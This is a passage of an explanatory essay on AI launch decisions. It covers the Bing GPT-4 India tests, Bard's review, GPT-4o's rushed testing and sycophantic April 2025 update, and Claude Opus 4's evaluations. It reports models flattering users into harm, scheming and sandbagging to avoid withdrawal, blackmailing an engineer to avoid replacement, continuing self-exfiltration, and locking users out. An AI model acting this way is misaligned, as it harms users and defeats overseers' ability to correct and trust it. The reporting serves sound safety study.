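Microsoft says that it and OpenAI have a joint Deployment Safety Board, with processes dating from 2021, which reviews powerful models before their first release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 New York Times report, carried by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo said he was told that the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing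 to stop the wider rollout. A Microsoft spokesman said the tests in India had not used any OpenAI model.

Contrary to the earlier denial, Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026. The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that the model was deployed before the board had evaluated it. She did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the companies to get used to following their own process before the models became more powerful.

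Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the reporter Keach Hagey. One director learned of it informally after a board meeting, according to the same account. It is still unclear whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4 or to an older model. If it was GPT-4, the joint board missed a warning about the technology that Microsoft launched eleven weeks later.

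### Bard

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but then decided that it was too risky to release. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing possible harms (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the executives who reviewed advanced technology that releasing AI was now the company's priority. The New York Times heard a recording of Jen Gennai, the head of Google's Responsible Innovation group, relaying Walker's remarks to her staff.

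*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. In December 2022, Gennai told her group that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on their readiness in several categories. She said child safety still required 100%, but 80 or 85% on fairness might be enough for a launch. Employees also said Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment.

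Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and promised a public release within weeks. A factual error in its promotional material cut the company's market value by more than $100 billion. The drop was a warning to Google about its chatbot's accuracy, but investors may also have been worried that Microsoft was pulling ahead, and a longer delay would have increased that worry.

In February a Google employee posted a message headed "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", which nearly 7,000 people viewed. Shortly before the release, Google asked employees to try the chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third thought its answers about scuba diving would probably get someone seriously hurt or killed. Bloomberg saw the internal documents, so there is good evidence that employees gave these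 warnings, but it is less clear whether the executives who made the decision read them.

In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation of Bard that recommended blocking its release. According to two people the Times did not name, Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai told the newspaper that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks to the evaluation. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, and that they had approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

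Neither newspaper quoted the original or the edited evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether the edits weakened or strengthened it. But Gennai's own explanation suggests that the senior leaders, who received a list of risks, were not meant to consider the reviewers' recommendation to stop. Leaders can fairly easily go ahead with a launch despite a list of risks, because a manager can answer each item with a filter or a disclaimer. A recommendation to block the launch would have forced them to say why they disagreed with the reviewers.

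Bard got facts wrong after the launch, as everyone, including Google, had expected. An Associated Press reporter who questioned it at length found it tamer than Bing, in a review carried by Fortune (2023). No well-known crash or diving accident has been traced to its advice. This is some evidence against the most alarming messages, although they described what would happen if someone followed the advice and did not estimate how many people would. Google also says it kept the release limited because of the internal debates. If so, the objections changed the launch without stopping it, and the reviewers may have helped prevent some harm.

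### GPT-4o

By 2024 OpenAI had made more formal promises. In the summer of 2023 it had told the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and it had also written the first version of its Preparedness Framework. GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply the framework, and a July 2024 Washington Post report, carried by the Sun Journal, describes what happened.

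OpenAI's leaders scheduled GPT-4o's launch for May. In April a member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests for catastrophic risks, told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and other leaders that time would be short. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed its procedures before the final model arrived and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

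Before testing of GPT-4o began, OpenAI invited employees to a party to celebrate the launch. The testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from colleagues. Fortune (2024), also citing unnamed sources, later put it at nine days. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the company's research on controlling far more advanced AI, resigned that week and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

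The Post relied mainly on three anonymous sources who feared retaliation, and the article quotes no internal documents. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." But OpenAI confirmed much of the story. A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed". He said that a week was enough and that top executives had fully supported the team, but that afterwards its members had said, "Let's not do it again." An OpenAI spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

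The two sides therefore mostly disagree about whether one week was adequate. The critics had no particular danger in mind and expected the model to pass. They objected that OpenAI had treated its new protocol as an afterthought, and they worried about what would happen if it did the same with a more dangerous model. GPT-4o did not lead to a catastrophe of the kind the tests were meant to detect. An April 2025 update made the model excessively flattering, but another week of testing for biological and cyber risks in May 2024 would not have prevented that. OpenAI's judgement that this model was safe enough to release held up, but this is little evidence that a week of testing would have caught a serious problem, since there may have been none to catch.

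### How a fixed date changes the cost of acting

Acting on a warning costs more as the launch date approaches, so under the cost-loss rule a late warning needs a higher probability of harm to change the decision. In the earlier worked example, the company stood to bear $500 million of the harm but launched despite a test result indicating about an 8% chance of harm, because a delay would have cost it $200 million. If its testers had found the fault three months before launch, engineers might have fixed it for $5 million without moving the date. The repair would have been worthwhile at any chance of harm above 1%, so the same test result would have led the company to make it.

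GPT-4o is the only one of these launches with clear evidence of an internal date set before the tests. Google had told the public to expect Bard within weeks, and Microsoft was racing its rivals. In March 2023, after the Bing launch, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run and that "Sometimes the difference is measured in weeks." An executive who believes this will see even a short delay as serious harm to the company. Schillace probably overestimated that harm, since Google released Bard six weeks after the new Bing and has remained one of the leading AI developers.

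A short deadline can also weaken the evidence. If the first tests are inconclusive, a week leaves hardly any time for a slower laboratory study. The Safety Advisory Group had less time to notice a weak test or ask for another. A rushed team is therefore more likely to get an ambiguous result, and the company would need a very strong one to justify a delay.

The party added little to the cost of delaying the launch. Money already spent on it would be gone whether or not OpenAI delayed, and rebooking a venue is cheap for a company of that size. The invitations probably mattered more because testers could infer from them what answer their bosses expected. An evaluator who then found something worrying would have had to explain why several hundred colleagues should change their plans, much as the engineers before the Challenger launch had to prove that the booster would fail.

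A launch date is still useful. Without one, teams can go on testing and improving a model indefinitely, and OpenAI's testers needed some idea of the schedule to book their evaluators. The fallback was a sensible way to handle the deadline. If launching the older version of GPT-4o would have cost the company in the example $25 million in lost sales, it should switch to that version once the chance of harm exceeds 5%, so the 8% result would now be enough. This assumes that the older version does not have the same fault, but two versions of one model are likely to share many faults, and the earlier tests might have missed the same things. A company could also set the length of the tests rather than the date, for instance by promising customers a launch no sooner than four weeks after the testers receive the final model. Then a late model would delay the launch instead of shortening the tests.

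## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts against good metrics

In April 2025 OpenAI had a new version of GPT-4o ready for ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. It had scored well on the company's tests, and users who tried it liked it, but some of OpenAI's own testers thought something was wrong with its manner. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what pleased them whether or not it was true or good for them.

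VentureBeat (2025) collected examples from users. One described a joke business selling excrement on a stick, and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Another pretended to have paranoid delusions, and ChatGPT praised their clear thinking. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. This unusually candid post is the main source for how the company made the decision.

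### Which tests could stop an update

OpenAI's review had four main parts. In offline evaluations, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts to measure its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to the model at length and judged whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should act. Safety evaluations checked for dangerous answers. In small A/B tests, some users received the new version while others kept the old one, and OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product.

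Of these, OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as "blocking". They dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide. A sycophantic model can harm someone who has no bad intentions and has asked for nothing forbidden. OpenAI also tested for some kinds of misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

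OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

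### "Slightly off"

The engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the Times that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did its vibe check. A member of the team said HH had felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in extravagant language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

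OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing of this update. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. Both accounts could be true if staff mentioned sycophancy on Slack but not in their formal feedback. In that case, OpenAI employees had identified the problem before the launch, but the people deciding whether to release the update received a weaker warning. The Times does not report whether any of the decision-makers read the Slack channel.

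OpenAI's leaders then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". They launched it because users who had tried it liked it, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

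If OpenAI had waited another week, it would have given up only a week of whatever HH added, since the older version was already running. It had not announced the update and expected users to find it fairly subtle. Releasing it also seemed low-risk because OpenAI could reverse it within days. That is a good reason to tolerate faults that merely annoy people, but a weaker one when a person in crisis might act on the model's advice the same evening.

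### Why the A/B test could not answer the doubt

The A/B tests measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. Good results were therefore at least as likely if the testers' doubts were correct as if they were mistaken, so the results were not evidence against those doubts.

This can be put in numbers with Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a probability:

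odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the model is sycophantic ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of sycophancy, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. If one update in ten made the model much more sycophantic (an invented figure), the odds would start at 1 to 9.

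| Evidence | Chance if sycophantic | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sycophancy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 10% |
| Testers say the model feels off | 60% | 15% | 4 | 31% |
| Offline evaluations look good | 90% | 90% | 1 | 31% |
| Users like it in the A/B test | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 37% |

The offline evaluations have a likelihood ratio of 1 because none of them tested for sycophancy, so they gave no evidence about it either way. The A/B result persuaded OpenAI to launch, but it should have made the company slightly more worried about sycophancy. Different numbers would change how much more worried, but the result would still be a reason for concern unless users are less inclined to favour a model that flatters them than one that doesn't.

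After OpenAI released HH, the April update, to everyone, its most vocal users complained about the flattery almost immediately. They may have been unlike the average user, or compliments that are pleasant at first may become tiresome with repetition. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement, supports the second explanation, since it attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A test that ran for several weeks and asked people how they felt at the end might have produced a result unfavorable to HH.

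In OpenAI's defence, "felt off" could have meant several things. If the testers worried that users would find the new tone irritating, an A/B test was a good way to check. Suppose that, given their remarks, there was a 20% chance that the tone would irritate people, a 30% chance of sycophancy and a 50% chance that nothing was wrong. If an irritating model has only a 20% chance of doing well with users, and the other chances are as in the table, a good result cuts the probability of irritation to 7% but raises that of sycophancy to 41%. The probability that something is wrong falls only from 50% to 48%. A manager who has heard only that the model feels off will probably think the good result resolves the testers' concern, even though it lowers only the probability of the less dangerous fault.

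HH had also been the users' favorite among several candidate versions, and flattery helps a model win that kind of comparison. If one of five candidates flatters users, a manager who picks the version users like best is more likely to choose it than a manager who picks at random, whose chance is one in five.

OpenAI could have checked the doubt directly by asking a few people to read answers from HH and the older version, without knowing which was which, and count the unearned praise. If 80% of sycophantic models failed such a check and 10% of the others did, a failure would raise the probability that HH was sycophantic from 37% to about 83%, and a pass would lower it to about 12%. The readers should be people who had not written the prompts, because someone who has just described his own business plan is a poor judge of whether it deserves praise. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes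 the newsletter Interconnects (2025), suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to overrule the vibe checks on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests. He was right about April 2025, but the general rule is doubtful. If testers object to most updates, the company learns very little from one more objection, and OpenAI did not say in its account how often its testers had objected before. The testers in the table deserve more weight because they are four times as likely to complain about a sycophantic model, and testers with worse judgement would deserve less.

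### Training on the same signal

After a model's basic training, OpenAI tunes it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes, including fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

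So OpenAI trained the update on users' approval and then tested it by measuring users' approval. Any flattery the update learned in training would also have improved its A/B test results, so the test was not an independent check. Someone at OpenAI who knew about the new reward could also have started with a higher estimate than the 10% in the table.

Some OpenAI staff had warned that overusing signals from users' choices could make GPT-4o unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in the blog post *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and from the start OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices, a method known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". People who worked on early versions said this brought little improvement in science or reasoning,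 but the model did far better than they expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between the answers of two models. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates despite the warnings.

This warning was in some ways better than the testers' remarks because it came earlier and identified a cause, so OpenAI could have acted on it by reducing the weight of one reward. But it applied to every update and included no probability or date. The Journal's sources are also unnamed, and it is unclear how senior the people who heard the warning were.

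### Usage as a goal

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of the product, told the Times that this was controversial among colleagues who cared about impressive research and didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, when he oversaw the update, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. According to the Journal, OpenAI also showed GPT-4o's contribution to daily user numbers on internal dashboards and praised it at staff meetings.

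Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, replied that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. People often do return for that reason, but they also return to a chatbot that flatters them, so a high return rate could reflect either. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to ChatGPT more, but it is a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign that users are doing well.

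HH's main fault seems to have looked like an improvement on the measures OpenAI chose. That explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that someone at the company foresaw the harm and accepted it for the sake of growth, which the reporting does not show. The usage figures also made delay less appealing, because holding HH back meant giving up a visible gain. One person who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that training on user signals had produced a "wow" bump in daily users. Nobody had a dashboard tracking how many users were losing touch with reality. The investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for psychological distress.

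### What the rollback restored

OpenAI had also received warnings about GG, the late-March version it went back to. During March, Sam Altman and other leaders had received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. After the HH episode, he wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

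The testers had therefore noticed an extreme form of a fault the product already had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March 2025, weeks before HH, and took his own life in April. His parents have sued OpenAI. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases. OpenAI and others say it is still unclear how much chatbots contribute to such crises and how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

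Concern about vulnerable users went back to at least 2020, when Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how an earlier model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI responded to the general concern at the time. It parted ways with Replika, an app whose users were becoming attached to AI companions, and in 2021 it banned developers from using its models for adult content. When users became attached to ChatGPT, OpenAI could not respond by cutting ties with an outside company, because ChatGPT was its own product.

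### The promise to block launches

On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It would act based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B tests looked good. This rule would have stopped the release of HH. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and announce even subtle changes to its models.

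OpenAI kept the promise about testing. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the model on 7 August, reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model, where lower is better. In early tests on real conversations, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. However, the section on sycophancy gives no score at which OpenAI would have held the model back, so readers can't tell whether a worse result would have stopped the launch.

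OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which resembles the mistake it made with the thumbs-up ratings. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that a model trained this way may learn to flatter people without their noticing, though he agreed that subtler flattery was a large improvement in the short term. If the grader misses subtle flattery in training and OpenAI uses a similar grader in testing, the test score will look better than it should. Some outside evidence suggests the improvement was real. Stanford psychiatrists working with the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

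OpenAI was slower with emotional dependence, which it was still working out how to measure when it launched GPT-5. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, described an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI said the update had reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65–80%. By the time the company released the new tests and the improved model, hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-5.

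OpenAI's smaller promises are easier to check. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI announced a change to the tone of one ChatGPT model, which Altman called "not a huge change". OpenAI had said nothing about HH in advance.

The best evidence that OpenAI had kept its main promise would be an update with good metrics that it held back because testers disliked its personality. Neither the Times nor the Journal describes such an update, though OpenAI would have little reason to publicise one. OpenAI did withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but that model raised safety questions that had little to do with flattery. The Journal reported that executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to make it better, but did not report that those employees were worried about the model's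 behaviour.

### GPT-4o comes back

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT without a notice period, and many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user described how GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman gave way within a day, replying on Reddit that OpenAI would bring the model back for subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it" (Willison, 2025). On 12 August, GPT-4o became available by default to all paying users.

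The promise of 2 May covered launches, and OpenAI could say that restoring an old model was not a launch. The restored version was not HH, and the company had adjusted the system prompt since April. There was also a humane case for restoring it, because suddenly removing something people rely on can hurt them, and adults can reasonably choose a warmer chatbot. But OpenAI had just published a test on which GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement, and it then returned GPT-4o to the people who had asked for it most insistently, some of whom were probably the most dependent on it. Altman's stated reason was again that users liked it. Keeping the old model for a few months while helping people move off it would have met the humane case just as well, but he tied its future to usage.

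The incentive to please users remained strong. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said it should be at the top of LM Arena. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had changed its training to keep the feedback from becoming too powerful. If those limits work, user ratings can help identify bad answers, as they did before, but outsiders cannot check how much weight OpenAI gives them.

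OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time after announcing the date in January. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some of them complained that GPT-5.2 had too many guardrails against the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

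## Claude Opus 4, May 2025: an evaluator's advice and a biological threshold

On 22 May 2025, less than four weeks after OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. An outside evaluator had advised against deploying an early version because it deceived people so readily, and Anthropic's own tests had not ruled out that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic disclosed both warnings on launch day. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticized for publishing their system cards late or not at all.

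### Apollo's advice

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge of them. Anthropic hired it to examine an early snapshot of Opus 4, a version saved partway through training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reproduces Apollo's summary. In most of the tests, the system prompt told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-propagating worms (programs that copy themselves between computers), fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. It could also underperform on purpose when it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

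Apollo thought the worms and notes would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. But the snapshot schemed so often that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

Apollo's warning was more specific than that of OpenAI's testers, who had said only that GPT-4o felt slightly off. Apollo named the behaviour, compared its frequency with that in earlier models and recommended a decision. It did not estimate how likely the behaviour was to cause harm outside a test. The tests were also artificial. Anthropic pointed out that they used toy company names such as "SocialMedia Co." and that none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic still found the increase in the behaviour over its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, highly concerning.

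### What Anthropic changed, and who checked

Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests and thought most of it happened because the snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts. Given such prompts, early versions would search simulated dark-web markets for weapons-grade nuclear material or help plan a terrorist attack. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data and changed its training in several other ways, because it doubted that the omission explained everything. Afterwards the model very rarely obeyed such prompts, and generally only if testers also wrote the beginning of its answers.

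Anthropic therefore did not release the version that Apollo had objected to. It is less clear whether Anthropic also followed the advice about internal deployment. It reviewed how model snapshots behaved in pilots inside and outside the company, so people were using some versions before the launch, though not necessarily the one Apollo tested.

Following the advice on release was probably easy for Anthropic. Apollo had tested the model early enough for Anthropic to fix the problems during training, and Anthropic already had a commercial reason to fix a model that would buy fentanyl for anyone who wrote the right prompt. OpenAI's testers had one week with the finished GPT-4o, so a similar discovery would have forced the company to delay the launch or fall back on an older version.

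The retest was the weak point, because Anthropic released the final model without results from Apollo's tests on it. Anthropic relied instead on its own automated audit, in which one AI model probes another in simulated scenarios, and concluded that Opus 4 now behaved roughly like other models already on the market. Anthropic designed, ran and interpreted this audit itself, knowing which fault it had tried to fix. In its later risk report on Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) disclosed that Apollo had not shared the full details of its tests. Apollo had good reason to withhold them, since a company that knows the test questions can train a model to pass them, but this meant that only Apollo could properly check whether its objection still applied.

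Apollo Research made that comparison after the launch and found that the released model schemed significantly less than the early snapshot. This supports Anthropic's judgement, but Apollo published the result, in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, on 19 June, four weeks after customers had begun using the model. If the result had been bad, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model instead of postponing its release.

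The improvement was also only relative. OpenAI and Apollo later tested several companies' models for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, and found them in Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two of OpenAI's own models. Developers also cannot count on getting a verdict from an outside evaluator. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to the list of work in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*.

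### What the released model still did

In Anthropic's best-known test, Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair, doing so in 84% of trials even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing its values. Earlier Claude models also attempted blackmail, but less often.

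The scenario let the model choose only between blackmail and accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% figure therefore doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would see blackmail.

A second problem was that if the model believed it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued the escape. This behavior was still largely present because Anthropic had begun to address it only very late in training. Anthropic accepted this because the model rarely started such attempts and because the company trusted its security to stop a model of this ability. The released model could also take drastic action against wrongdoing. When testers told it to take initiative and let it discover serious misconduct, it frequently took steps such as locking users out of their systems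 or emailing journalists and the police.

Anthropic judged that Opus 4 was about as likely as its earlier models to take misaligned actions, although customers would probably give a more capable model more power. In October 2025 it published a reassessment, reviewed by METR, which put the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe at "very low, but not completely negligible".

None of these findings blocked the launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered dangerous abilities in weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous work, and the deception assessment was a first-time pilot. No rule governed Anthropic's response to Apollo's advice, so the company could weigh it as it liked, but it had less freedom with the biological results.

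### The bioweapons planning trial

A model reaches the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reaches this threshold must have the ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic measured this most directly with an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

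| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Sonnet 3.7, from the previous round of testing, had scored 1.53 under the updated rubric. Opus 4 scored 2.53, which was within the acceptable range, and every participant still made critical errors. But Anthropic considered the result too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out the danger.

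That was a sensible reading of such a small trial. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given a ratio of 2.86, above the lower threshold. The trial could help show that a model posed little risk, but it could hardly have shown that one was dangerous, because the upper threshold of 5 was badly placed. With the internet-only group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic had an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if this means the difference between the two scores, perfect plans would have missed it as well.

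Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous ability, and 0.72 on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists noted a substantially higher risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 answered 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons better than experts did, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and far below the threshold of 27.

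Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July 2025 comparison of seven companies, credits only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. But OpenAI had published a larger trial in January 2024, which tested its older GPT-4 model with 100 participants.

### Why "cannot rule out" was enough

Under the policy then in force, which Anthropic has since rewritten, a model needed the stronger protections if it reached the threshold or if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below. The burden of proof therefore fell on anyone who wanted to release the model with weaker safeguards, the reverse of the situation on the eve of the Challenger launch. Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, was far enough below the threshold to keep the older protections.

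Anthropic also had new safeguards ready when the ambiguous results came in, so it could release Opus 4 with them instead of delaying it. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company noticed after releasing Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 that its models were improving on biological tasks, and decided to give its next top model stronger protections whether or not tests showed a need.

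The main safeguard is a set of classifiers that monitor users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of dangerous information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Vetted organisations doing legitimate research can receive exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get past all its defences. To prevent theft of the model, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold it. Because the model's files are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them and might get caught.

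Anthropic described the extra computing cost as moderate and expected the classifiers to block some harmless questions. It could remove the protections later if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A company can accept a precaution on these terms even when the probability of harm is low, as in the earlier example where ready safeguards cost $30 million and a delay cost $200 million.

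This makes the episode a weaker test of Anthropic's policy than it appears. If the safeguards had not been finished, the same rule would have required Anthropic to hold back its best model because of a trial with about ten people in each group. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided which protections were necessary, would have had a strong reason to treat 2.53 as a pass.

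### OpenAI and Google take similar precautions

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks by browsing the web and using software. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. At the start of August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. In tests of whether it could help with such weapons, the model reached an early-warning level, which means it may be close to one of Google's Critical Capability Levels. Google added safeguards while it studied the question further.

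Within about ten weeks, three competitors had each released a model with extra protections against a danger they had not confirmed. This probably made each company less likely to lose customers over its filters, since the other two had similar ones.

### What experts had forecast

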